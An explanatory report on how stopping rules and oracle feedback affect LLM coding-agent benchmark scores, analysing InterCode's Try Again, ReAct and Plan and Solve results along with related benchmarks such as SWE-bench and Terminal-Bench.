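# Oracle feedback and self-determined stopping in evaluations of LLM coding agents

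## How a coding agent is run, stopped and graded

A coding agent is a large language model (LLM) that works on a programming task by issuing commands to a computer and reading the output. Researchers measure these agents on benchmarks, collections of tasks with known answers. Because an agent works in several steps, every benchmark needs a rule for when to end a run, and two are common. Under oracle stopping, the test program compares the work with the right answer after each step and ends the run at the first match. Under self-determined stopping, the agent submits its work when it judges that it is done, and it learns nothing about the right answer before then.

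The same model can get very different scores under the two rules. If the test program reports success as soon as an agent's work is correct, it is unclear what the score shows about an agent that must decide for itself when it is done. Most agents outside a benchmark must do so, because a programmer who asks for a bug fix seldom has a finished set of tests that settles whether the fix is right.

### One database task, turn by turn

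A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers put it inside a harness, a program that runs the commands the model writes and adds their output to the model's next prompt. A turn is one command and its output, and an episode is a whole run on one task. Another program, the grader, compares the result with the ground truth (the answer key) and returns a verdict or a numerical reward. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

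*InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of short database, shell and Python tasks, includes an episode that shows all of these parts. A version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 is asked for the name of the TV channel that carries the series with the episode "A Love of a Lifetime", and it has at most ten turns.

The agent starts with no information about the database, so on its first turn it lists the tables, which are `cartoon`, `tv_channel` and `tv_series`. On the second turn it lists the columns of `tv_series` and finds one called `Channel`. On the third it looks up the channel for that episode and gets the number 700. The answer must be a name, so on the fourth turn the agent searches `tv_channel` for a row whose `channel_number` is 700. The database returns an error because that column doesn't exist. On the fifth turn the agent lists the columns that `tv_channel` does have.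 On the sixth it looks up the series name where the `id` is 700 and gets "Sky Radio". On the seventh it writes `submit`, which ends the run.

The grader then compares the last output the agent obtained with the output of a reference query, which joins the two tables in a single step. The outputs match, so the reward is 1. The agent needed two queries to do what the reference does in one, but this doesn't lower the reward because the grader compares only results.

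The work was correct after the sixth turn, but the agent could judge this only from the output, where it had asked for one name and received one. Under oracle stopping, the harness would have graded the sixth turn and ended the episode, so the agent would not have had to decide whether to stop.

### States, actions, observations and reward

Yang and colleagues describe this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an actor that changes its surroundings without seeing all of them. The state $s_t$ is everything in the environment at turn $t$, such as the tables of a database or the files on a disk. The agent issues an action $a_t$, which is either code or the special keyword `submit`. If the environment can parse and run the code, the state changes to $s_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(s_t, a_t)$, where $\mathcal{T}$ stands for the effect of running it. The agent then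 receives an observation $o_{t+1}$, the printed output, and chooses its next action from the instruction and what it has done and seen so far. When it submits, at turn $m$, the grader computes the reward

$$r = \mathcal{R}(s_m, \text{submit}), \quad 0 \le r \le 1,$$

where 1 means that the task is complete.

The same description applies to work on whole software projects. *ANTE* (2026), a study of how to train coding agents, defines the state as the full code repository and the container (a sealed-off virtual computer) that holds it. An action is one tool call, and the reward is 0 or 1, given only at the end.

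For database tasks, Yang and colleagues use a reward that can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If $A$ is the list of records that the agent obtained and $G$ the list from the reference query, then

$$r = \frac{|A \cap G|}{|A \cup G|} \cdot \frac{\tau + 1}{2}.$$

The first factor is the overlap between the two lists. In the second, $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from 1 when the shared records are in the same order to −1 when the order is reversed. For example, if each list has five records and they share three, in the same order, the lists contain seven different records in total, so the reward is 3/7, or about 0.43. If all five records were correct but in reverse order, the reward would be 0.

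The reward depends on the state the agent leaves behind. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

Harnesses also limit turns or computation, since an agent that never submits would otherwise run forever. Evaluators differ in how they treat a run that reaches the limit. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) forces a run that has used up its budget to submit one of the answers it has. *SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which models direct a simulated household robot, counts an episode as a success only if the agent itself calls `stop`, so an agent that finishes every chore but runs out of budget before stopping fails.

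Some agents also stop by accident. *ReAct Agent*, the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for a standard agent in its testing software, describes models that state a next step but then issue no command. The harness then sends a message encouraging the model to continue, or to submit if it has finished. An explicit submit action lets evaluators distinguish a deliberate stop from an accidental one.

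### Execution feedback and grading feedback

An agent can receive two kinds of feedback during an episode. Execution feedback is the output of the agent's code, such as rows of a table, an error message, or the result of a test that the agent wrote itself. Grading feedback is the grader's judgement of whether the answer is right, or how close it is. Grading feedback that the agent sees before its final submission is called oracle feedback. An evaluation with oracle feedback, oracle stopping or both is called an oracle setting.

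In the television task, both the error on the fourth turn and the output "Sky Radio" on the sixth were execution feedback. The error was strong evidence that the query was wrong, but the output was much weaker evidence that the last query was right, because a query for the wrong channel would also have printed a name without an error. An agent can learn more from execution by writing tests for its own code, but those tests depend on its understanding of the instruction. If the agent has misread the instruction, wrong code may well pass.

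*PEARL* (2026) illustrates this division clearly. Its agent translates a planning problem from ordinary language into a mathematical model, writes Python code for it and runs a solver. The agent can see whether the solver found an optimum, the optimum's value and the results of any checks in its own code. The evaluation compares that value with the reference answer only after the episode, and the agent never sees the comparison. An agent that has modelled the wrong problem can therefore still see the solver report an optimum.

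Many current benchmarks withhold grading feedback in the same way. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks in which the agent issues shell commands until it considers the task complete. The grader runs its hidden tests only after that, in the same container. *PLE* (2026), a benchmark of 85 engineering tasks, is stricter because the agent cannot reach the grader. When the agent exits, the harness collects its files and grades them outside the agent's container.

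Changing one setting can give an agent feedback from the grader, even when the task and model stay the same. By default, UK AISI's standard agent has one attempt, so its first submission is final. If an evaluator raises the `attempts` setting to three, the harness scores each submission and lets the agent continue after a wrong one, so the agent learns that its first answer was wrong.

In this report, an oracle always supplies the grader's verdict. Some coding benchmarks use the word differently. In the oracle setting of *SWE-GPU-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model receives the files that the reference solution edits. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), an "oracle patch" is the reference solution itself.

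### What the scores count

Six measures recur in this field. The examples in the table are invented, and those for success rate, reached success and submitted success describe the same 100 episodes, in which the agent decides when to stop.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Share of episodes with a final reward of exactly 1 | 54 of 100 episodes end with reward 1: 54% |
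| Error rate | Share of actions that the environment cannot parse or execute | 40 of 500 actions fail to run: 8% |
| pass@1 | Probability that a single attempt at a task is correct | 3 of 10 attempts are correct: 30% |
| pass@k | Probability that at least one of k attempts is correct | The same 10 attempts with k = 2: 53% |
| Reached success | Share of episodes in which the work was correct at some turn | 60 of 100 episodes: 60% |
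| Submitted success | Share of episodes in which the agent handed in correct work | 54 of 100 episodes: 54% |

Partial work doesn't count toward the success rate, so the database answer with a reward of 3/7 is a failure. The error rate is the share of commands that fail, not the share of tasks. In the television episode, one of seven actions failed, an error rate of about 14%, but the agent still solved the task. An agent can also have an error rate of zero and solve no tasks, if all its queries run without errors but return the wrong rows.

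The usual way to estimate pass@k comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. The evaluator draws $n$ attempts at a task, counts the $c$ correct ones, and computes

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over all tasks. The quotient is the chance that $k$ attempts, picked at random from the $n$, are all wrong. With ten attempts and three correct ones there are 45 possible pairs. In 21 of them both attempts are wrong, which leaves 24 of 45, or 53%. The shorter formula $1 - (1 - 0.3)^2$ gives 51%, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. They also note that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle who knows the tests pick the best of the $k$ attempts, which ties the measure closely to oracle stopping.

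Each attempt in pass@k starts afresh, unlike the turns of an episode, which build on each other. *AgencyBench* (2026) instead defines "Pass@k" as the share of tasks that an agent passes within $k$ rounds of feedback from a simulated user, who responds whenever the work scores below 60%. Even its "Pass@1" allows a round of feedback, so it differs from the pass@1 in the table.

Reached and submitted success bear most directly on the choice of stopping rule. Let $y_t$ be 1 if the grader would accept the work as it stands after turn $t$, and 0 otherwise. An episode counts towards reached success if any $y_t$ is 1, and towards submitted success only if the work is correct when the agent hands it in. Reached success is therefore always at least as high as submitted success. In the invented example the gap is six episodes. In each of them the agent had correct work, failed to recognise it and went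 on changing it, an error known as false rejection. If the agent then judged the damaged version finished and submitted it, it also committed the opposite error, false acceptance. The final score records neither error. Dahal and colleagues compare a run that never produces a correct proof with one that has a correct proof in memory but submits a flawed revision, and both get the same mark.

An evaluator can measure reached success without telling the agent anything. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) did this for five models on versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. They saved the agent's patch (its changes to the code) after every step and ran the hidden tests on each distinct patch after the run ended. Across the settings they report, 1 to 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch ended with an incorrect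 one. For the model Laguna-XS.2 on tasks in nine programming languages, that share was 8% and submitted success was 48.0%, so reached success was about 52%. This four-point gap is modest, but it could easily reverse the order of two closely ranked models.

Robotics researchers drew the same distinction years before coding agents existed. In *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017), an agent follows written directions through a building and must choose to stop within three metres of the goal. The paper also reports what each agent would have scored if it had stopped at the point on its path closest to the goal, which it calls an oracle stopping rule. People scored 86.4% when they chose where to stop and 90.2% under the oracle rule. A program that walked in a random direction scored 13.2% and 18.3%.

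*A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) treats a large gap between the two figures as a sign of difficulty in learning when to stop. But chance can also produce a gap. The random walker cannot recognise the goal, yet it gains five points because its path sometimes happens to pass close by.

A published "success rate" measures submitted success if the agent ends the episode, and reached success if the grader ends it at the first correct result. Even reached success can differ between the two stopping rules for the same model. For example, an agent that submits wrong work on the third of its ten turns gives up the other seven, whereas oracle stopping would have let it use them to keep working.

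## The two stopping rules in the InterCode benchmark

The television task comes from InterCode, the clearest published example of the two stopping rules used side by side. Yang and colleagues ran one model, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, on the same tasks with several prompts. One prompt used an oracle setting, and the others let the agent decide when to stop. The oracle setting scored 26 percentage points higher on one set of tasks and 11 points lower on the other. The 2023 models and their scores are now outdated, but the experiment still shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a stopping rule from the effect of a prompt.

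### The tasks and their rewards

InterCode's two main environments are a MySQL database and a Linux system with a Bash command line. The SQL environment has 1,034 questions about 20 databases. The questions come from an older dataset called Spider, which sorts them into four levels of difficulty.

The SQL reward is based on the overlap between two lists of records, and a record counts only if it matches completely. For example, Yang and colleagues give no credit for ("Ross", 29) if the reference has (29, "Ross"). Any output that isn't a list of records, such as an error message, earns 0.

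The Bash environment has 200 tasks. To build it, the researchers took commands from a dataset called NL2Bash and kept those that combine at least four utilities, which are small programs such as `find` and `sort`. They then rewrote vague instructions so that they named actual files. Some tasks ask for information, such as the number of files in a folder. Others ask for a change, such as new permissions for a file, and some ask for both. The grader therefore has to check the printed output and the state of the files:

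$$r = 0.34\,\text{sim}(A_{\text{out}}, G_{\text{out}}) + 0.33\,\bigl(1 - \text{erf}(d)\bigr) + 0.33\,c$$

Here $\text{sim}$ is the similarity between the words in the agent's latest output and the reference output, from 0 to 1. The term $d$ is the number of file changes that only the agent or only the reference command made. The error function, erf, turns this number into a penalty of 0 for no such changes, 0.84 for one and almost 1 for two. The term $c$ is the share of files changed by both that ended up with the right contents. If no file was changed by both, $c$ is 1.

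This formula gives a lot of credit for doing nothing. If a task asks only for information, an agent that leaves the files alone gets 0.66 whatever it prints. If a task requires one file change and the agent makes none, it still gets at least 0.38. Yang and colleagues call the three weights arbitrary. The weights affect what an agent learns if it can see the reward, but they don't affect the success rate, which counts only rewards of exactly 1.

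### Prompts and endings

The simplest way to run a model on InterCode is Single Turn. The model gets the instruction and writes one command, which the grader scores.

In the oracle setting, called "Try Again", the agent has up to ten turns. After each command, the harness prints the output and a reward between 0 and 1, which the prompt describes as a measure of how close the command is to the correct answer. The episode ends when the reward reaches 1 or the turns run out, so Try Again combines oracle feedback with oracle stopping. The prompt suggests that the agent first learn about the system, but it contains no worked examples. It also forbids the agent from writing anything except code, so the agent cannot reason in words.

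ReAct, a widely used format for agents, has the model write a short thought before each action. The agent sees the program's output but no reward, and it ends the episode by submitting. The prompt contains worked examples. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who later reran several of InterCode's prompts in *StateFlow*, report that the SQL version has four complete episodes.

Under Plan and Solve, the agent first writes a plan, guided by three sample plans. It then carries out the plan one step at a time, and after each command it sees the output and the next step. The episode ends when the plan is complete. Yang and colleagues count this as the agent's own judgement of when to stop, but the agent makes it before seeing any of the database.

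The researchers chose these endings deliberately, using Try Again to explore how well agents correct errors from feedback and the other two to test how well existing reasoning methods work on interactive coding. Both aims are reasonable, but the resulting scores measure different things. Yang and colleagues also wanted Try Again to mirror human software development as closely as possible, although programmers seldom get such a number after every command.

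The reward can also be of little use. On the television task, which the ReAct agent solved in seven turns, the Try Again agent first queried a table called `table1`, which doesn't exist. It then listed the tables and their columns, but its next two queries used column names the database couldn't find. Its seventh command joined the right tables on the right columns but requested the channel number as well as the name, and a record with an extra field doesn't match the reference. Under the SQL formula, this query gets a reward of 0, the same as a command that only lists the tables. The agent kept changing its query and failed after ten turns.

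### What Try Again added to a single command

Yang and colleagues compared Single Turn and Try Again on seven models. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | SQL, Single Turn | SQL, Try Again | Bash, Single Turn | Bash, Try Again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4 | 9.1 | 73.7 | 34.0 | 48.5 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 10.5 | 47.3 | 34.5 | 46.5 |
| text-davinci-003 | 7.4 | 15.6 | 24.6 | 38.7 |
| text-bison-001 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 17.0 | 22.5 |
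| chat-bison-001 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 17.7 | 19.2 |
| StarChat-16B | 8.9 | 9.7 | 17.7 | 23.7 |
| Vicuna-13B | 2.6 | 6.3 | 16.0 | 24.5 |

Every model did better with Try Again on both sets of tasks, but oracle stopping makes this result almost certain. If an agent's first command is correct, the episode ends and counts as a success, as it would in Single Turn. If the command is wrong, the agent has nine more chances, so the extra turns can only add successes. The result is not guaranteed, because the two prompts differ and may lead an agent to write different first commands.

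GPT-4's success rate on SQL rose from 9.1% in Single Turn to 73.7% with Try Again, but much of that improvement could come from looking up table names rather than correcting errors. In Single Turn, the model has to query a database without knowing what its tables are called, so even a skilled programmer would often fail. With Try Again, 60.3% of the second commands from a GPT-3.5 model on SQL looked up names using `SHOW TABLES` or `DESC`.

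To test this explanation, Yang and colleagues added the database schema (the list of tables and columns) to both prompts and reran three of the models.

| Model | No schema, Single Turn | No schema, Try Again | Schema, Single Turn | Schema, Try Again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 10.5 | 47.3 | 67.9 | 72.8 |
| text-bison-001 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 61.4 | 63.9 |
| chat-bison-001 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 49.2 | 54.9 |

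Giving gpt-3.5-turbo the schema cut the advantage of Try Again by about seven-eighths, from 36.8 points to 4.9. This slightly overstates the role of the names, because a model that already solves 67.9% of the tasks has less room to improve. As a share of the tasks that Single Turn failed, the gain still fell from 41% to 15%. A single command with the schema also beat ten turns without it, by 67.9% to 47.3%.

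The remaining 4.9 points are the combined effect of error messages, a look at the actual data, nine further attempts, the visible reward and the automatic stop. Yang and colleagues read them as evidence that interaction does more than supply missing information. The difference in gains by difficulty supports this, with 2 points on easy questions and 8 on hard ones, where the agent has more to work out by experiment. But the ablation cannot show how much of the gain the agent would have kept if it had to decide for itself when to stop.

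On the project's leaderboard, InterCode (2023) lists gpt-3.5-turbo at 72.82% on SQL and text-bison-001 at 12.9%. The gpt-3.5-turbo score matches its Try Again run with the schema, while the text-bison-001 score matches its Try Again run without it. When both models had the schema, the gap was 9 points rather than 60.

### Why the oracle setting lost on SQL

The comparison between Try Again and the self-stopped prompts uses only gpt-3.5-turbo. The table gives its success rates in percent, along with those from reruns by Wu and colleagues on a later version of the model.

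| Prompt | What ends the episode | SQL, Yang and colleagues | SQL, Wu and colleagues | Bash, Yang and colleagues | Bash, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try Again | Reward of 1, or ten turns | 47.3 | 56.4 | 46.5 | 49.5 |
| ReAct | The agent submits, or ten turns | 58.7 | 50.7 | 20.5 | 32.5 |
| Plan and Solve | The plan is complete | 49.1 | 47.7 | 28.0 | 23.5 |

In the original SQL runs, Try Again scored lowest, even though its agent saw a reward after every command and could not miss a correct answer or ruin one. An oracle gives an upper bound only for the same policy, meaning an agent that would choose the same actions in the same situations. If the grader checks such an agent's results without giving it feedback and ends the episode at the first correct one, the agent's score can't fall. But it can easily score lower than a different agent that writes better queries.

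A short calculation separates the two effects. Let $O$ be the success rate with oracle stopping and $S$ the success rate when the agent submits. Then

$$O_{\text{Try Again}} - S_{\text{ReAct}} = \bigl(O_{\text{Try Again}} - O_{\text{ReAct}}\bigr) + \bigl(O_{\text{ReAct}} - S_{\text{ReAct}}\bigr).$$

The left-hand bracket is the difference between the prompts' scores when the grader ends every episode, and it can be positive or negative. The right-hand bracket is ReAct's gain from oracle stopping, which is at least 0. On SQL the total is 47.3 − 58.7 = −11.4 points, so the left-hand bracket must be −11.4 or lower. ReAct would therefore have beaten Try Again by at least 11.4 points if the grader had ended ReAct's episodes too.

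The prompts' contents make this plausible. ReAct's agent could reason in words before each action, and its worked examples included a failed query followed by a search for the right table. The schema ablation had shown how much the right table names matter. *How Can LLM Guide RL?* (2024) reports the scores by difficulty. ReAct led Try Again by 21 points on medium questions, 8 on easy ones and 3 on hard ones, but the two were about even on the hardest questions, at 20.5% for ReAct and 21.1% for Try Again.

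Rewriting a few examples in the prompt can also change which method wins, even when the stopping rules stay the same. In the reruns by Wu and colleagues, Try Again led ReAct on SQL by almost 6 points. They then edited ReAct's examples so that the agent explores the tables before it writes its first query, and ReAct's score rose from 50.7% to 57.7%, just above Try Again. With GPT-4-Turbo, however, the edited prompt lowered the score from 60.2% to 57.9%.

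### Why it won on Bash

On Bash, Try Again led ReAct by 26 points in the original runs and by 17 in the reruns. The calculation gives no useful bound here, because its lead could come from the prompt, the stopping rule or both.

Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward. On SQL it is nearly always 0 or 1, so the agent learns little from it about its progress. On Bash each correct command can earn partial credit, which can guide the agent towards a full solution. Partial credit was common in their Bash results. With ReAct and gpt-3.5-turbo, the average Bash reward was 0.77 at a success rate of 32.5%, so failed episodes earned about 0.66 on average. The same calculation for SQL gives 0.04.

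However, an agent also earns 0.66 on an information task if it prints something useless and changes no files. Much of the partial credit on Bash may therefore reflect lenient scoring rather than progress on the task. An agent can still learn from changes in the reward between commands, but a high reward doesn't mean that it is close to a solution.

The Single Turn results suggest that guidance from the reward doesn't fully explain the gap between Try Again and ReAct. With one command and no feedback, gpt-3.5-turbo solved 34.5% of the Bash tasks. Its success rate was 12 points higher with Try Again and 14 points lower with ReAct. More than half of the gap is therefore ReAct's shortfall against Single Turn, which a helpful reward in Try Again can't explain.

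One likely cause is that the grader can penalize an agent for checking its work before submitting. Success on Bash requires the latest output to match the reference output exactly. Suppose that a task asks for new file permissions and the reference command prints nothing. An agent sets the permissions correctly, lists the folder to check them, and submits. The latest output is now a folder listing, so the reward is below 1. With Try Again, the harness would have ended the episode as soon as the permissions were right. Self-determined stopping would then lose tasks that the agent had correctly judged to be finished. This is an inference from the grading rule, and it would take the logs to find out how often it happened.

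The breakdown by file system also suggests a mismatch between the prompts and the grader. *How Can LLM Guide RL?* reports that Plan and Solve solved none of the tasks on InterCode's first file system, where Single Turn solved 30%. On the second, ReAct solved 5.7% and Single Turn 39.6%. When Wu and colleagues switched ReAct from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4-Turbo, its Bash score fell from 32.5% to 31.5%. If the main problem were a lack of skill, the stronger model should have improved the score.

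The exact match can also hurt an oracle run. In one Try Again episode, the task was to compute a checksum (a short code that identifies the contents of files) for all the Python files in a folder. The agent's fourth command did the same work as the reference command, then trimmed a trailing hyphen from the output. Most people would accept that answer, but the episode continued for six more turns and ended in failure. An oracle reports a particular grader's verdict, which can differ from what a user would consider correct.

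ReAct and Plan and Solve also differed greatly in which tasks they solved, although neither showed the agent a reward. At least one of them solved 76 of the 200 Bash tasks, but both solved only 21. On SQL, at least one solved 708 tasks and both solved 407. The prompt alone can therefore change which problems the same model solves. Even a perfect judge choosing the better of the two attempts at each Bash task would have reached only 38%, below Try Again's 46.5%.

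### How people did under self-determined stopping

Yang and colleagues, who are proficient in SQL, also attempted 15 randomly chosen questions themselves, in the same environment as the agents and with at most ten turns. The episode didn't end automatically at a reward of 1, so they had to decide when to submit. They solved 13 of the 15 (87%).

Comparing the participants' result with GPT-4's 73.7% under Try Again favours the model, because the people worked under the stricter rule and oracle stopping could only have raised their score. The sample is also very small. Thirteen successes in 15 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 62% to 96%, which includes GPT-4's score. The participants had also built the benchmark, so they presumably knew its conventions better than an outside programmer would.

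The agents tended to write one long query that answered the whole question and then adjust it, while people split the question into steps. For example, to find the average weight of the most popular dog breed among owners, a person might first find the breed and then use that answer in a second query. This lets them check each intermediate result, which is valuable when no grader will confirm the final one.

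### The comparison that is missing

InterCode's published results do not include a full run of the same prompt under both stopping rules. In each comparison between the rules, the prompts also differ in their instructions, their worked examples and how much reasoning they let the model write out.

The closest attempt is a small experiment that Yang and colleagues call Plan and Solve + Refine. The agent carries out its plan as before, and the grader checks the result. If the result is wrong, the harness sends the agent a message that there still seem to be issues with its answer and gives it up to three more turns. The agent sees no numerical reward, but the message is oracle feedback because it appears only after a failure.

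This version solved 45.5% of 44 randomly selected SQL tasks, whereas plain Plan and Solve had solved 49.1% of the full set. The researchers concluded that the addition brought no significant improvement. But the extra turns came only after a failure, so they can't have lowered the score. The difference is probably due to chance, since the margin of error with 44 tasks is about 15 points in either direction. That is also too wide to detect a modest benefit. Running both versions on the same 44 tasks would have been much more informative.

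*Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on 234 of the SQL questions, with ten steps and a single submission. The model solved 75% with a ReAct-style prompt and a small set of human-written examples, and 82% when it could draw on a selection of its own successful episodes from other questions. A small model that had to decide when to submit thus scored higher than GPT-4 had with an oracle in 2023, although on a subset of the questions.

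Sarukkai and colleagues also reported a pass@5 of 82%, compared with 75% for a single attempt, using the same human-written examples in the prompt. The 7-point difference comes from fresh attempts, so it doesn't measure what the agent would gain if a grader stopped it at the right moment within one attempt.

*Bash Command Execution on InterCode Bash* (2026), a page on the benchmark results website Wizwand, lists GPT-5 at 72%. It gives no stopping rule, so this score can't be compared with GPT-4's 48.5% with Try Again or with the lower scores from prompts that let the model decide when to stop.

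The missing experiment would be simple to run. An evaluator could leave the ReAct prompt unchanged, let the agent decide when to submit, and measure both how often it reaches a correct result and how often it submits one on the same episodes, as Cim, Topcu and Kandemir did on SWE-bench. A second set of runs could end each episode at the first correct result and otherwise let the agent use all ten turns, still without showing it a reward. A third could add the visible reward. Comparing these runs on the same tasks would separate the effects of stopping at the right time, losing turns by submitting too early, and seeing the reward.

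## Which feedback counts as an oracle

InterCode's Try Again prompt is a clear oracle setting, because the agent receives a number that the grader computes from the correct answer. Other feedback, such as compiler errors, failed tests and a user's replies to questions, is harder to classify. All of it helps an agent correct its work, and benchmarks differ in which kinds they allow. Anyone comparing two scores needs to know whether either agent had help that it would lack outside the benchmark.

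### How much each kind of feedback reveals

The table runs from the feedback that reveals least about the grading to the feedback that reveals most.

| Feedback | What the agent learns about the grading |
|---|---|
| Compiler output | Almost nothing, except that code which doesn't run will fail |
| Results of tests the agent wrote | Nothing beyond the agent's own reading of the task |
| Results of example tests in the task | Whether the work handles the cases that the user chose to give |
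| Pass/fail verdict | Whether the work passes every hidden test |
| Graded reward | How close the work is, for example the share of hidden tests it passes |
| Names of failing hidden tests | Which requirements the work fails to meet |

An agent that knows which hidden tests fail can work out the share that pass, and from that the verdict. With ten hidden tests, a verdict has two possible values, a share has 11 and a list of failing tests has 1,024. Test names can also be clues, since a failing `test_empty_list` points almost directly to the bug. The full output of a failing test reveals even more because it often includes the expected result.

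A graded reward that rarely takes a middle value, as on InterCode's SQL tasks, reveals little more than a verdict.

This order doesn't determine which kinds of feedback count as an oracle. Example tests may repeat some of the grader's tests, but if the user included those examples in the request, the agent already has them.

### The use that a score should predict

The definition of oracle feedback used so far is easy to apply, but it also covers cases where the user has the same grader and would let the agent run it. A better criterion for judging a score is whether the agent would have the feedback in the use the score is meant to predict. If it would not, the feedback is an oracle.

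Whether feedback counts as an oracle depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score. Suppose an agent writes a function and sees the results of 20 unit tests after each attempt. For a team that writes its tests before its code, the score is a fair prediction of the agent's performance because the agent would have the tests in practice too. If a team instead gives its agent bug reports from customers, the test results are an oracle because the agent wouldn't have them. Automatically stopping the agent when its work becomes correct is also part of the oracle if nobody would be there to stop it at that moment in practice.

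*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction in its survey of self-correction, in which a model revises its own answer, with or without outside tools. It calls a method realistic if people could use it in real applications, and unrealistic if it needs information that real applications lack, such as ground-truth answers. Two well-known methods are unrealistic by this definition. RCI used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, and Reflexion used them as feedback in its question-answering experiments.

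Kamoi and colleagues then divide realistic methods into fair and unfair ones. A method is fair if the model makes its best effort at the first answer, using all the information available to it for corrections. For example, a method that consults a search engine only when revising is unfair, because the model could have searched before it answered. Some of the improvement then comes from starting with a needlessly weak answer. They count code interpreters as fair because a model can't easily use one to improve code before writing it.

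InterCode's comparison between Single Turn and Try Again has two problems: the start is unfair because the prompts omit the table names, and showing the model its reward is unrealistic. Yang and colleagues fixed only the first problem when they added the database schema to both prompts.

Applying the survey's categories to coding agents takes some care. An interpreter is a realistic tool, but it can run the agent's own tests or the grader's hidden tests, and only the hidden tests would be unavailable in ordinary use. The categories also depend on whether any real application would have the information, while a particular score usually has to predict performance in one kind of use.

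### Hard cases

**Example tests.** HumanEval, a set of short Python problems from Chen and colleagues, describes each function in a comment, often with a few sample inputs and their results. Running these samples does not give the agent an oracle, because they are part of the request. Results from the grader's tests are an oracle unless the intended user would also supply those tests. A retry result on HumanEval is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tests the agent saw.

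**A project's existing tests**

Most large software projects have a test suite that anyone working on the code can run. Aider (2024), the project behind an open-source coding assistant, describes a harness that used such tests on 300 SWE-bench tasks. The harness accepted a solution if the edits succeeded, the code had no syntax errors and the existing tests passed. Otherwise it started again from scratch, up to six times, alternating between two models. The grader's hidden tests were not used until all the runs were over.

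By this criterion, the retry loop is not an oracle setting, despite resembling one, because a real user could set up the same loop. The existing tests were also a weak guide to correctness. The harness found an acceptable solution for all 300 tasks, but only 79 (26%) were correct. Of those 79, 61 came from first attempts and 18 from retries.

SWE-bench's grader also checks that a patch doesn't break features that already worked, so an agent that runs the existing test suite can learn part of its grade in advance. This is acceptable for the same reason as before.

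**A flag that the target confirms.** In a capture-the-flag exercise, a player breaks into a computer system to find a secret string called a flag. If the agent guesses a password and the system lets it in, that confirmation isn't an oracle, because a real attacker would get it too. But UK AISI's documentation includes an example agent that gets three attempts at each flag, with the harness grading each one. A contest website might do the same, so the score could predict contest results, but a real intruder looking for valuable data gets no such feedback.

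The flags in this example all begin with `picoCTF`, so an agent will usually recognise one when it finds it. The extra attempts may therefore add little to the score.

**Proof assistants** are programs that verify every step of a formal mathematical proof. The same program can serve as both the grader and the user's tool, so an agent can see the verdict any number of times without gaining an unrealistic advantage. Kamoi and colleagues also classify Baldur, a system that repairs proofs using a proof assistant, as fair.

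This holds only if the user supplies the theorem in formal language. If the agent has to translate it from English, it can mistranslate the theorem and the checker can still accept the proof. Telling the agent whether its translation is correct would count as oracle feedback.

**Running time.** *ProcArena* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks in which a model has to speed up a slow database procedure. The grader first checks that the new version behaves correctly. It then divides the running time of a reference solution by that of the model's version, so a score of 1.0 means the two are equally fast.

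Running time is not an oracle, because any programmer can time their own code. The ratio of that time to the reference solution's is an oracle, because a user who needs faster code doesn't already have the fast reference solution. The check on behaviour is less of an oracle, because the agent could run the slow version on some inputs and compare the results. The benchmark avoids these questions by giving models a single submission and no tools on the speed tasks.

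### How current evaluations are set up

The next table applies the criterion to current evaluations, assuming that the score should predict how well an agent works without a finished set of tests.

| Evaluation | Feedback before the final submission | What ends the run | Oracle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | None from the hidden tests | Depends on the harness | No, unless the harness leaks test results |
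| SWE-rebench | Existing tests and the agent's own scripts | The agent submits | No |
| Terminal-Bench | Output of the agent's commands | The agent declares the task complete, or time runs out | No |
| Aider's polyglot benchmark | Results of the grading tests after a failed first try | The tests pass, or the second try ends | Yes |
| UK AISI's standard agent, one attempt | Output of the agent's tools | The agent submits | No |
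| UK AISI's standard agent, several attempts | A verdict on each submission | A correct submission, or the last attempt | Yes |
| ProcArena, interactive tasks | Compiler output, trial runs and a simulated user's answers | The agent submits, or the step limit | No |

On SWE-bench, a model gets the text of the bug report and the code from before the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) states that the model does not see the tests. But teams usually run their own evaluations, so the benchmark's rules can't guarantee this for every published score.

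SWE-rebench, which runs every model in the same harness, warns that teams may report pass@N as pass@1 or implicitly use the final tests. In a chart of SWE-bench results, Aider's developers mistakenly placed a competitor's pass@3 score beside their own pass@1 score. The competitor's page hadn't labelled the number clearly, and Aider's developers later corrected the chart.

SWE-rebench's instructions let the agent write temporary scripts and run existing tests, but not change those tests. The session ends when the agent runs `submit`. The agent's position is similar to that of a programmer who has a bug report and a working copy of the project.

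Terminal-Bench's *Tasks* instructs people who write new tasks to leave test scripts out of the container image, so the agent can't find them during the run. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each reply from the benchmark's reference agent, Terminus 2, has a field for whether the task is complete.

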